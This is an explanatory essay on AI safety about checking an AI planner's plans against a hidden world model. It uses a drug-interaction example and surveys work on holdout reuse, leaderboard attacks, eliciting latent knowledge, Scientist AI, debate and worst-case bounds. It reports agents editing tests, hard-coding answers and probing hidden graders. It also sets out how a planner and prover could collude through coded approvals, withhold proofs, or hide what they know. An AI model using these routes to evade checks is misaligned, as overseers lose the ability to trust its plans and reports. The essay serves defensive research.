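Machine-learning researchers face this problem when they reuse a holdout set, which is data kept out of training to test the finished predictor. For a predictor fixed in advance, the chance that a test on n examples misjudges its accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n), which corresponds to δ. For 1,000 predictors fixed in advance, about 2,400 hidden examples are enough to be 99% sure that the test misjudges accuracy by less than five percentage points. If the researchers instead choose a predictor after 1,000 yes-or-no answers about the hidden data,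 the argument from answer strings requires about 140,000 examples. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the usual holdout guarantee as exponentially worse in k when each choice depends on earlier answers.

Reusing a holdout set can make a predictor look more accurate than it is, as Dwork and colleagues showed in an experiment. They generated data with 10,000 variables and random labels, so no predictor could truly be more than 50% accurate. They then built a predictor from the 500 variables that best matched the labels in the training set, considering only variables that showed the same match in the holdout set. When tested on that same holdout set, the predictor appeared to be over 63% accurate.

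An attacker can raise its score on hidden data without seeing any of that data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes such an attack on competitions where a public leaderboard scores each entry against hidden labels. The attacker submits random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps the lists that score above one half, and combines them by majority vote. Each list it keeps matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With k submitted lists and n hidden labels, the score rises above one half by an amount that grows like √(k/n), but the attacker gets no better at labelling new data.

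Blum and Hardt's remedy is to announce a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, provided each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the hidden data needed with this remedy grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Copies of a planner would be like extra accounts. Dwork and colleagues also proposed adding random noise to the answers, so that no answer depends much on any single hidden example. This suits an accuracy score, which averages thousands of examples, better than a safety check, where a drug pair's result may need to depend on a single fact in the model.

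In ordinary research, reusing a test set seems to do much less harm than these attacks do. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting among 1,785 entries to a real competition. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites replications in which researchers made new test sets for well-known image benchmarks and found little or no overfitting from reuse.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation for why agents may not overfit to validation data that is hidden from them. Agents running Anthropic's Claude developed predictors on eight datasets, and a fresh agent could largely reproduce their results from a 32-token description, which is too short to hold much about the peculiarities of the hidden data. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. But when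 the agents could read the validation data and had instructions to maximise the score at all costs, they overfitted. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on unseen data.

So the reassuring record of ordinary research doesn't apply to a planner that is trying to get a particular kind of plan approved. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that deliberately searched a hidden test by writing a script that sent different settings to the grader, made 128 calls, and kept the settings that scored best. Even without such scripts, scores accumulate. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

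### Errors that a planner can guess

The bounds are useful only if δ is small, and δ depends on what the planner knows before it asks anything. Suppose the drug model's builders relied on published trials. The planner knows from case reports that a certain pair of drugs damages the kidneys, and it knows that no published trial tested that pair. It might then be 90% sure that the pair will pass. With δ = 0.9, both bounds exceed 1 once the planner has two attempts, and its first attempt will probably succeed.

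A planner can infer something about the checking model without seeing it, just as a programmer can guess where verified software is likely to have bugs. For example, a planner trained on the medical literature has seen which topics have been studied little, and may be able to guess that the model is weak on them.

The planner may also come from the same AI system that helped write the model. Dalrymple's earlier version of the ARIA thesis proposes making several copies of one pretrained AI system and training each for a different job. Some copies help people write the model, and one becomes the system that acts. Such a planner could draft its own version of the drug model and check what the draft had left out. Human experts would have corrected some of the same omissions in the real model, but probably not all.

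An experiment with program code shows that a hidden test can catch failures that known tests miss, but that programs can be tailored to the test if its details leak. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three AI models write fast programs for graphics chips. Software scored each program on known settings and kept the best, which Gallego then tested on a hidden setting. Of the 53 programs that had become faster on the known settings, 16 did not become faster on the hidden one. In three tasks, however, the instructions had accidentally named the hidden setting, and some programs contained a special section for it. When Gallego removed the names and repeated the runs, the four special sections that had depended on them disappeared.

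Gallego concludes that hiding a setting makes for a valid test only if the AI also can't list the possible settings. If a program has to work with one of two standard encryption settings, an AI can prepare for both without knowing which one the tester will use. The gaps in a drug model don't come from such a short list, but they are far from random.

Hiding the model still has some value even when the planner guesses well. If each harmful proposal has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that ten all pass is only 35%, so people would probably see at least one rejection. That would help them only if the rejection looked suspicious. A planner that can't see the model may have many harmless plans rejected because it can't adapt them to the model, and the rejection of a harmful plan could easily look like one of those.

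### Plans that come with proofs

Hiding the checking model from the planner conflicts with one of the main attractions of guaranteed safe AI, that an AI system can prove its own plan safe. Such a proof starts from the checking model's statements about the world, so whoever writes the proof has to see them.

The earlier ARIA thesis relies in several places on disclosing information about the checking model. AI systems search for proofs, and when a proof is invalid, the software returns a counterexample or an informative error message. Developers can add counterexamples to the planner's training. They can also use the verifier to rule out unsafe actions during training, so that the planner never practises them. These methods help the planner produce plans that pass, as intended, but they also reveal a great deal about the model. A five-character error message has more than a billion possible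 values, so it could reveal as much as 30 pass-or-fail results.

Developers also can't hide the checking model from a planner they train inside it, as in Dalrymple's original scheme, because the planner learns the model by practising there. They could train the planner in one model and check its plans against another. That would catch plans that depend on a quirk of the training model, but not an omission that both models share. For example, two models based on the same published trials would both lack the kidney interaction.

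Developers could also separate the planner from the prover. The planner describes a plan without seeing the model. A second AI system, which does see the model, looks for a proof, and the verifier checks it. The planner learns only whether the plan passed. ARIA's earlier design already has separate components for writing the model, finding proofs and acting, so developers would mainly have to cut off the feedback between them.

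Hiding the checking model would make planning less efficient. A planner that can see the model can add a safety margin exactly where the proof needs one. Without that access, it may have to add margins everywhere, and good plans may fail the check because they need a small change that the planner has no way to discover.

The prover also becomes a source of risk. It can't alter a plan, but it can choose which plans to prove safe. Suppose the planner submits 1,000 ordinary plans, each with a 0.001 chance of being a false pass. If the prover does its best on every plan, the first one to go ahead has about a 0.001 chance of being harmful. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 is harmful, and a prover that knew which plans were harmful and was trying to get one through could withhold its proofs for all the others. The verifier would find nothing wrong with the proof it received,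 and it can't tell whether a missing proof was withheld or impossible to find.

If the planner and the prover worked together, the prover could also use its answers as a code. The planner would submit harmless plans that the prover could easily prove safe, and the prover would approve or fail each one to convey one bit about where a gap lies. As in twenty questions, the planner could use the answers to narrow down the gap's location, and the risk can reach 2ᵏδ. Two copies of the same AI system might find it easy to cooperate this way.

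Developers can make both problems less likely by using several unrelated provers and accepting a proof from any of them, since no single prover could then block a plan. They could also use a prover trained only on mathematics and computer science, like the one Dalrymple and colleagues propose. If it really knew nothing about medicine, it couldn't pick out the harmful drug pairs.

### Coding agents that could not see the tests

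The closest experiments hide software tests from coding agents. The agent's program corresponds to the plan, and the tests correspond to the checking model.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed some tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, either by altering one expected result or by adding a second test that required a different result. They told the agents to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong. Any program that passed had to violate the description, so each pass was a close counterpart of a false pass.

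On 349 tasks repairing real software, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test or gave a different answer the second time they received the same question. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on these versions fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored their performance on the original tasks, but some still found ways to cheat.

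Feedback had a smaller effect. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues also let agents report a faulty task to a human. This cut GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tasks from 54% to 9% when it could see the tests, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

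This is good evidence that hiding a check can work, but the errors were unusually hard to guess. An AI model had invented them for the experiment, and nothing in the task or in general knowledge of programming would lead an agent to expect them. In the terms used earlier, δ was tiny. The omissions in a drug model may be easier to guess, because they have causes that a planner may know about.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents correct but incomplete tests. The agents built 30 programs, from a small data reader to an operating system, and could see tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the features, as real use would. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but they often did much worse on the hidden ones.

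| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler from an early attempt | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table in place of a compiler | 97% | 0% |
| Database with separately written features | 100% | 35% |

A compiler translates programs into instructions a computer can run. The lookup table instead stored the expected outputs for the visible test programs. An automatic search that kept the program with the best visible score chose this table over the real compiler. Such deliberate tricks were rare, and most of the gap came from features that didn't work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also cautions that a program may fail hidden tests without any cheating.

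The gap tended to grow with the size of the program, and stronger models had smaller gaps. Showing agents some tests of combined features reduced the gap for the database from 35 to 9 percentage points but increased the gap for the compiler by 25. Zhao and colleagues note that the hidden tests are finite, so a program that passes them all may still be wrong.

These results apply only partly to world models. A test suite covers a limited number of inputs. An agent that doesn't know which ones has a strong reason to write a program that works on every input, because that is the surest way to pass. A checking model gives a verdict on every plan, but some of its verdicts are wrong. Hiding the verdicts gives the planner no comparable reason to avoid harm.

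Hidden tests are also much easier to replace than a hidden model. A tester who knows what a program should do can write new tests every week and get the right answers by running a correct version of the program. But building a second drug model with different errors requires new medical knowledge.

Hiding anything from a capable agent is also difficult in practice. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists coding agents that reasoned about hidden tests and the grader's workings before choosing a final version. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) deliberately leaves the hidden tests accessible to measure how often agents read them.

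### Keeping a key secret instead of a model

In 1883 the Dutch linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Cryptographers have followed this principle ever since, publishing their methods and keeping secret only a key, which is short, random and easy to replace if stolen.

The errors in a checking model make a poor cryptographic key. They weren't chosen at random, so nobody can calculate how hard they are to guess. If the model leaks, its owners can't simply generate a new one with different errors.

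People could follow Kerckhoffs's principle more closely by publishing the model and adding a random check after the planner has submitted its plan. Suppose they randomly pick 5% of approved plans for laboratory tests that would reveal any harm. Even if the planner knows this rule, it can't predict which plans they will pick. If it submits 50 harmful plans that the model passes, the chance that all of them escape testing is only 8%. But on average 19 harmful plans would go ahead before a test caught one, so random tests are more useful for discouraging a planner that wants to avoid discovery than for preventing the first disaster.

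Choosing one of several checking models at random can stop fewer harmful plans than running them all. If only one of ten models would reject a harmful plan, a random choice stops the plan one time in ten, whereas running all ten stops it every time. Random choice makes sense mainly when running every model is impractical. If all ten models omit the same interaction, neither method will detect harm caused by it.

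Randomness is more effective against a prover that tries to manipulate a calculation. Some verifiers estimate a plan's risk by simulating many possible futures. Suppose the model gives a plan a 1% risk of harm, and the prover must submit 1,000 simulated futures. If it can choose the random numbers, it can keep trying new ones until none of the 1,000 futures contains harm, which would take about 23,000 attempts on average. The earlier ARIA thesis suggests taking the numbers from a public source that nobody controls. The prover then gets one attempt per submission, although it could get more by resubmitting slightly different plans. This makes the estimate of risk within the model more trustworthy, but doesn't address risks the model leaves out.

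### Losing the help of outsiders

Hiding the model also keeps it from people who could correct it. A doctor who wrote one of the case reports might notice the missing interaction at once, but only if she can read the model or learn its results. Outsiders found the Lean kernel bugs and the errors in libcrux because anyone could examine the code. The earlier ARIA thesis called for work on the modelling tools to be public by default, partly so that ideas could spread faster.

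Suppose doctors read the published drug model and report 400 of the 500 harmful pairs, and the builders correct those errors. The planner with the imperfect signal described earlier would then flag 90 of the remaining 100 harmful pairs and 4,990 harmless ones, so about 1.8% of its approved proposals would be harmful. If the builders had kept the model secret and received no reports, the share would have stayed at 8.3%, because this planner works without access to the model.

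Secrecy is safer, however, against the planner that knew a million harmful plans. If publishing the model reduced its gaps from ten to two, the planner could read the model and might well find one of the two. If the model stayed secret and kept all ten gaps, each attempt would have only one chance in 100,000 of finding one. Secrecy therefore helps most when the model is already very good, its errors are hard to guess, and the planner gets few attempts. Early models of medicine are unlikely to meet those conditions.

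Developers could try to get both benefits by showing the checking model only to reviewers who agree to keep it confidential. They could also publish it after the planner's training ends and keep the planner offline, although the next planner would probably be trained on it.

Some reviewers may not need to see the model. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) gave coding agents a programming problem and one correct solution, but not the official tests. The agents wrote their own tests, which the researchers used to recheck 20,375 programs that had passed the official ones. Doctors could similarly submit drug pairs they know to be harmful and tell the builders which ones passed. They would have to keep those results secret until the builders had corrected the model, because the results would give the planner the list it lacks of harmful pairs that pass.

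## Giving the checker what the planner knows

In the drug example, the planner that had read the case reports knew about only 40 of the 500 harmful pairs that the checking model passes. If it told the model's builders about those 40 and they corrected the model, the other 460 would still pass, but the planner couldn't tell them from the harmless ones. Before the correction, it could make every proposal a false pass by choosing from the 40 it knew about. Afterwards, a pair it picked at random from those that pass would be harmful less than one time in a thousand.

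The builders can therefore remove the knowledge advantage with an imperfect model, as long as it contains everything relevant the planner knows. Even one omission matters, because a planner that withheld a single pair could propose that pair for every patient.

### Overseers that miss one thing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called this general problem informed oversight. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an overseer estimates how good each of another system's actions is and rewards the system accordingly. If the estimate accounts for everything the system knows, the system does best by choosing actions that are good. But when the system knows something the overseer has missed, it may get a higher reward for an action that only looks good.

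An overseer can be much smarter than the system it oversees and still miss something. A system told to write a novel might copy passages from one obscure book, and the overseer might have to search every book in print to catch it. Similarly, a planner can be worse overall than the checking model at predicting drug interactions and still know of a few pairs that the model gets wrong.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define an overseer that would not have this weakness. It would be too much to require the overseer to be more accurate on every question, because even someone who learns a true fact will sometimes revise another belief in the wrong direction. He based the definition on trust instead. Let E₁ stand for the overseer's estimates, E₂ for the system's, and E for those of an outside observer. The overseer dominates the system if, for every quantity X and any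 information Φ about what the two of them believe (with some technical restrictions),

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

An observer who hears that the checker estimates the risk of a pair at 0.001 and the planner estimates it at 0.9 must therefore still expect 0.001. Anyone who would trust the planner's estimate instead, because the planner may have read something the checker hasn't, doesn't regard the checker as dominant. Christiano calls a family of overseers universal if, for every system, it contains a member that dominates that system, ideally using only slightly more computing power than the system does.

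Such an overseer would solve the problem during training. If the planner prefers one plan because the overseer rates it higher, and people still trust the overseer's ratings after hearing what the planner believes, then those people must also expect that plan to be better.

Universality is very demanding, though. Much of what an AI system knows is rules of thumb that survived training because they worked, and nobody can put them into words. The overseer can't ignore them, because their success is a reason to believe them. Christiano gives the extreme case of a program that simulates a room atom by atom. If two people are in the room, the program in some sense has beliefs about them, and the overseer has to work out what the atoms imply about the people. He considered several practical designs and thought none would be universal without further ideas.

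Even a universal overseer would not stop every harmful choice. The planner that pursued a blood marker raised the risk to 8.3% without knowing anything about kidneys. A checker with the same knowledge would know which pairs improve the marker but would have no more reason than the planner to expect kidney damage.

### Two reporters with the same score

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied how to get at knowledge that a system has but does not express. In their example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. One network predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for the sequence with the best rating. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the video would look perfect. To predict that video, the network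 must somehow represent the tampering.

To question the network directly, Christiano and his co-authors add a reporter, a second output of the same network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand well enough to label, such as clumsy break-ins and obvious tampering. The hope is that it will also answer truthfully about scenes people don't understand.

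Two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. The "direct translator" converts the network's own picture of the room into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, and the training data exclude such scenes because nobody could label them correctly. If 50 of 10,000 training scenes did fool the labellers, the human simulator would match all 10,000 labels and the direct translator only 9,950, so training would favour the simulator.

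A drug model could fail in the same way. Suppose doctors label the training cases using a standard blood test, and one pair of drugs damages the kidneys without changing the test result. The direct translator would report the damage, but the human simulator would report healthy kidneys, as the doctors would.

In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved by mistake when the hand was only in front of the ball and looked as if it was grasping it.

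One suggested fix was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator responds to details that the camera can't show. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could defeat this. The reporter could use the network's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that would fit the video. Its answers would then vary a lot but contain no more information about the diamond.

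### The problem in 2026

Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have either made significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge or gained a clear sense of why it was hard. Progress has been clearer in understanding the difficulty than in solving the problem. In a 2026 blog post, Anthropic includes eliciting latent knowledge among tasks that are hard to supervise, which it contrasts with alignment failures, such as deception, that have public benchmarks.

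*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument about the two reporters into theorems. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a network learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the network may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict instead of whether the code is correct. The two predictions differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

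Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest system or an imitator. This second theorem doesn't show that the imitator is likely. It covers training methods that don't favour one equally capable system over another, so it might not apply to a method that examined the network's internal workings and favoured honest systems. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, which leaves out the problem of identifying people in a model of the world that describes only atoms.

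The Alignment Research Center has moved towards studying the internal workings of neural networks. According to a copy of its research page on Longterm Wiki, it is working on mechanistic explanations of networks, and its near-term aim is to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. A method that did this might reveal rare behaviour that tests on random inputs miss.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a different approach, in which developers tell a language model during training how good the current evaluator is, across a range from poor to good. When they use the trained model, they tell it that the evaluator is ideal, hoping it will use knowledge it would otherwise not express. The method relies on evidence that models often hold relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. But the training examples come from real evaluators, so the model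 has to extrapolate to an ideal one, and it may extrapolate only to a very careful person.

### A checker as capable as the planner

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and founder of the research organisation LawZero, wants to build the checker differently from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and is designed to have no goals and no memory between questions. When a planner proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

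This design gives up the readable model and the formal proof, so the checker can be a neural network as large as its developers can afford. The proposal requires the checker to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an April 2026 interview in which Bengio went further and described using one model to suggest actions in answer to some questions and estimate their risks in answer to others. He argues that such a planner couldn't trick its checker as a separately trained planner might.

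Sharing a model gives the planner and checker the same stored knowledge, but a planner that searches for the plan with the lowest estimated risk will still favour plans whose risk the model underestimates.

The checker also needs enough computing power. To calculate the chance of harm exactly, it would have to add up an enormous number of possible explanations and outcomes, so a network learns to approximate the sum. Developers can improve the approximation with more computation alone, because the world model generates the training examples. This brings the answers closer to those the world model implies, but they may still be wrong. If the planner reasons about a plan for a day and the checker answers in a second, the planner may notice a consequence the checker has missed, even though both started with the same facts. Bengio and his co-authors would let the checker reason for longer about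 difficult questions.

They also expect limited computation to favour theories that are easy to compute with. Chemists, for example, rely on approximations because solving the equations of quantum physics for large molecules takes too much computation. A checker that uses similar shortcuts may be excellent on ordinary drug pairs but miss an unusual interaction.

### What LawZero has proved

A checker with goals of its own might deliberately pass harmful plans. LawZero's main theoretical result in 2026 concerns this danger. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a training process that never selects a predictor for the effects its predictions have on the world. They group the possible predictors by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be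 the most that training can multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, which are unlikely to arise by chance, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern.

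The argument is plausible for a checker that would have to mislead people over months to cause a disaster. It doesn't cover the 500 harmful drug pairs, because a single honest mistake can let one through. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Their result therefore addresses whether the checker will deceive people, but not whether it knows enough to catch an informed planner.

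### Whether people can read the hidden variables

Greenblatt raised another objection in the discussion of the guaranteed-safe paper, before LawZero's proof appeared. If a predictor were as good as the planner, and people could read from it every hidden variable that matters for harm, they could judge plans easily. They might not even need a formal definition of harm, since they could look at the variables and decide. But reading those variables from the predictor is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and in Greenblatt's view a proposal that assumes people can do this leaves the difficult part unsolved.

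Skalse agreed that extracting the variables from a network trained to predict raw sensor readings would require solving that problem, and he was not optimistic about doing so. He proposed instead training a separate network to predict only the relevant variables, using cases where people know the true values. Greenblatt replied that people can always label some scenes in which the diamond is or isn't in the vault. The difficulty is with scenes they can't label. Skalse's method is more promising for kidney damage that doctors can confirm with a biopsy than for damage that no current test detects.

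Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the problem in how they prepare the data. They record most text as a claim that somebody made, and reserve plain factual statements for things like direct measurements and proofs. A case report would enter the data as "a doctor reported kidney failure after this pair of drugs". The system must then treat the truth of the claim as one possible explanation of why the doctor made it. If ten doctors independently report the same thing, a real interaction explains the reports more simply than ten separate mistakes. People can then ask how probable the interaction itself is, rather than what a doctor would say about it.

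This seems better than training a reporter on human verdicts, because nobody rewards the system for agreeing with people. But the system still has to learn that "this pair damages the kidneys" means that the damage occurs, not that careful doctors would eventually conclude it does. Both readings explain almost all medical records equally well. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor the true facts because they explain more evidence more simply, but acknowledge that this assumption needs testing. They also concede that eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", since a network could hold beliefs that it never expresses in words. Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems like the Scientist AI.

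According to Wiblin, LawZero plans to test the idea by training small models from scratch and comparing them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to adapt existing open models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. LawZero has raised about $35 million, and a full-scale model would cost billions. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and worry that it will arrive too late. If the best planners are far ahead of any Scientist AI, the checker won't meet the condition of equal ability, however honest it is.

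### Judges who know less than their advisers

A checker that knows less than the planner might still be able to judge its advice. If the checker can't test anything and simply follows the planner, it is always right when the planner is honest and knows the answer, and always wrong when the planner lies. Verifying even one fact independently should help.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models can use such a fact. In a simple game with two options, a reporter announced each round's result. At some point the reports changed, either because the payouts had been swapped or because the reporter had started to lie. The history looked identical in both cases. The models then received a verified record of one round's real result, along with the reporter's claim about it, and had to decide whether the reporter was honest.

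The models caught lying reporters almost every time. But a 72-billion-parameter model also labeled an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed, and 58% of the time when the payouts had moved. A 70-billion-parameter model from another family made the same mistake 26% and 48% of the time. The verdicts also depended on irrelevant details, such as which letter stood for "honest".

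Suppose 90 of 100 advisers are honest, and the judge catches all ten liars but wrongly accuses 38% of the others. It will accuse about 44 advisers, 34 of them honest. When the judge is assessing a claim that a drug pair is safe, these mistakes only cause it to reject good plans, but when an honest planner is warning that a pair is harmful, the same mistake leaves the checking model's error uncorrected.

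Another possibility is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. One debater might argue that two drugs are safe to take together, and the other might produce a case report showing that the combination caused harm. The judge would only have to read that report, not the whole medical literature. Suppose that in 60% of disputes the debater with the right answer can point to something the judge can check, and that the judge guesses at random in the rest. The judge would then be right 80% of the time.

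Debate helps less when the evidence is a faint pattern across 100,000 patient records that the judge can't examine. It also depends on the debaters opposing each other. If both are copies of a planner whose goal is to get the pair approved, the copy assigned to attack it can serve that goal by attacking it badly. Christiano hoped that longer debates between perfect debaters would let a judge keep up with more complex systems, but he did not expect real debates to achieve universality without additional mechanisms.

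### Repairing the model with the planner's own facts

The most direct way to close the gap is to ask the planner where the checking model is wrong. This would work well if people could be sure of an honest answer, but a model corrected on the planner's word is only as reliable as the planner. Each fact the planner supplies therefore needs a test that it can't influence. Some facts take far more effort to test than others.

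| What the planner tells the builders | Independent test | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| A published report describes kidney failure after this pair | Read the report | Minutes |
| One drug slows the breakdown of the other | Test the drugs on liver cells | Days or weeks |
| The pair harms fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients | Follow about 3,000 patients and find no harm | Months or years |
| The planner has disclosed every harmful pair it knows | No conclusive test | Unknown |

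The first test takes little work because finding the report was the hard part. It works as long as the planner couldn't have written or altered the report, though a doctor may still have to judge whether the drugs caused the damage. Testing a claim that a pair is safe takes much more work. If a pair harms one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients still has a 5% chance of showing no harm. Running a trial of that size for each of the 499,500 pairs would require about 1.5 billion patients.

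If the builders accept every warning without a test, a planner could use false warnings to steer the choice, even though each one only makes the model reject more plans. Suppose 100 pairs for some disease pass the check and ten are harmful. If the planner falsely warns against the 90 safe pairs, only harmful ones remain. The builders can still block a pair as soon as they get a warning, but they should test at least some of the warnings before they rely on the remaining pairs.

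Random tests of the planner's facts, like random tests of approved plans, are likely to miss rare errors. If ten of the planner's 200 facts are false and the builders test 20 at random, they have about a 66% chance of finding at least one false one. If only one is false, the chance of finding it is 10%, and that one may be enough to get a harmful plan approved.

It is even harder to detect when a planner withholds what it knows. The builders could delete 50 known interactions from a copy of the model and see whether the planner reports them. A planner that withheld a tenth of its knowledge at random would almost certainly leave out at least one of them. But a planner that could guess which facts the builders already knew would report all 50 and withhold the facts they didn't know, so like the human simulator, it would be truthful wherever people could check.

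## Guarantees that hold whatever the planner knows

People don't need to find out what a planner is withholding if no unsafe plan can pass the check. Let r(π, m) be the probability that plan π violates the safety specification in world m. Suppose the checking model is a set M of possible worlds, and the verifier approves a plan only if r(π, m) is at most 0.001 for every m in M. If the real world belongs to M, the real risk of any approved plan is also at most 0.001. This limit holds whatever the planner knows or wants. Even a planner that has read every case report and wants to do harm can't find an approved plan that exceeds the limit, because none exists.

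A uniform bound limits the chance of error to some value η in every permitted situation. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the error rate stays at or below η whatever the planner chooses. An average-case bound doesn't give this protection, because a planner that changes how often each situation arises can raise the error rate from ε to C·ε. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that a more capable system also encounters different problems from the ones its owner would have faced, so good average performance on the owner's problems is not enough. A uniform bound covers both sets of problems, provided they lie within M.

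The only remaining uncertainty is whether the real world belongs to M. If people are 99% sure that it does, there is at most a 1% chance that any approved plan exceeds the limit, whether the planner submits one plan or a million. The 1% figure assumes that the planner did not help write M. By contrast, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ gets weaker with every step. If the real world lies outside M, the protection may disappear completely, because a planner that knows how reality differs from M could make every proposal a false pass.

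### Allowing for every action an AI could take

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a uniform bound for the software that connects an AI model to its tools. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It represents the AI as a procedure with no body, so the verifier must assume that the AI could return any action of the permitted type. The proof shows that the software blocks every forbidden effect for every possible sequence of actions, so the result doesn't depend on information about the AI's training, abilities or goals. Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents.

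The proof assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the interface it describes, but a bug in the operating system or hardware could provide another route. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, and recommend adding ordinary isolation software underneath. Their method also can't check what a message means, so an AI that is allowed to email a technician could lie to the technician.

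### Leaving room for what nobody knows

People can build a set of possible worlds that includes the real one without knowing which one it is. A conservative model does this by allowing every outcome its builders can't rule out. Specialists in formal methods call such a model a sound over-approximation. It allows everything that can happen in reality, and may allow other things too. Dalrymple and colleagues define the idea for models that merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones. Every step the detailed system can take must correspond to a step the coarse model allows.

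Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example from biology. To show that a virus can't infect people, a checker could pair each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether that pair could let the virus in. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect the cell. A virus with ten proteins and a cell with 2,000 kinds of surface protein would require 20,000 small calculations. A rule that requires every virus to pass this check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. The rule covers only infection, so a toxin that damages cells from outside would need a separate rule.

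The most cautious model rules out nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues put this case at the top of their scale of world models, where there is no model at all and the specification must hold in every possible world. A program can meet such a specification if the specification concerns only the program's own output, such as a requirement that a valve setting never exceed 100. No program could meet a requirement that the setting harm nobody, because there is a possible world in which every setting harms someone.

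### Judging a plan by its worst case

Knightian uncertainty is doubt to which nobody can reasonably assign a probability. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making, combines Knightian uncertainty with ordinary probability. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) represents a belief as a set of probability distributions and values an action by its expected result under the distribution in the set that is worst for that action. The set must be closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members.

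In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind. In one test it chose between two slot machines. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, but the exact values could change every round, possibly in ways meant to reduce the agent's winnings. The agent always chose the second machine, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4.

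In another test, the machine that gave rewards more often could also be a trap that occasionally took away 1,000 points. Aryal and colleagues compared the worst-case agent with ordinary Bayesian agents, which started with an estimate of how common traps were. Regret is how many fewer points an agent gets than it would have with the best possible choices.

| True share of worlds with a trap | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
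|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

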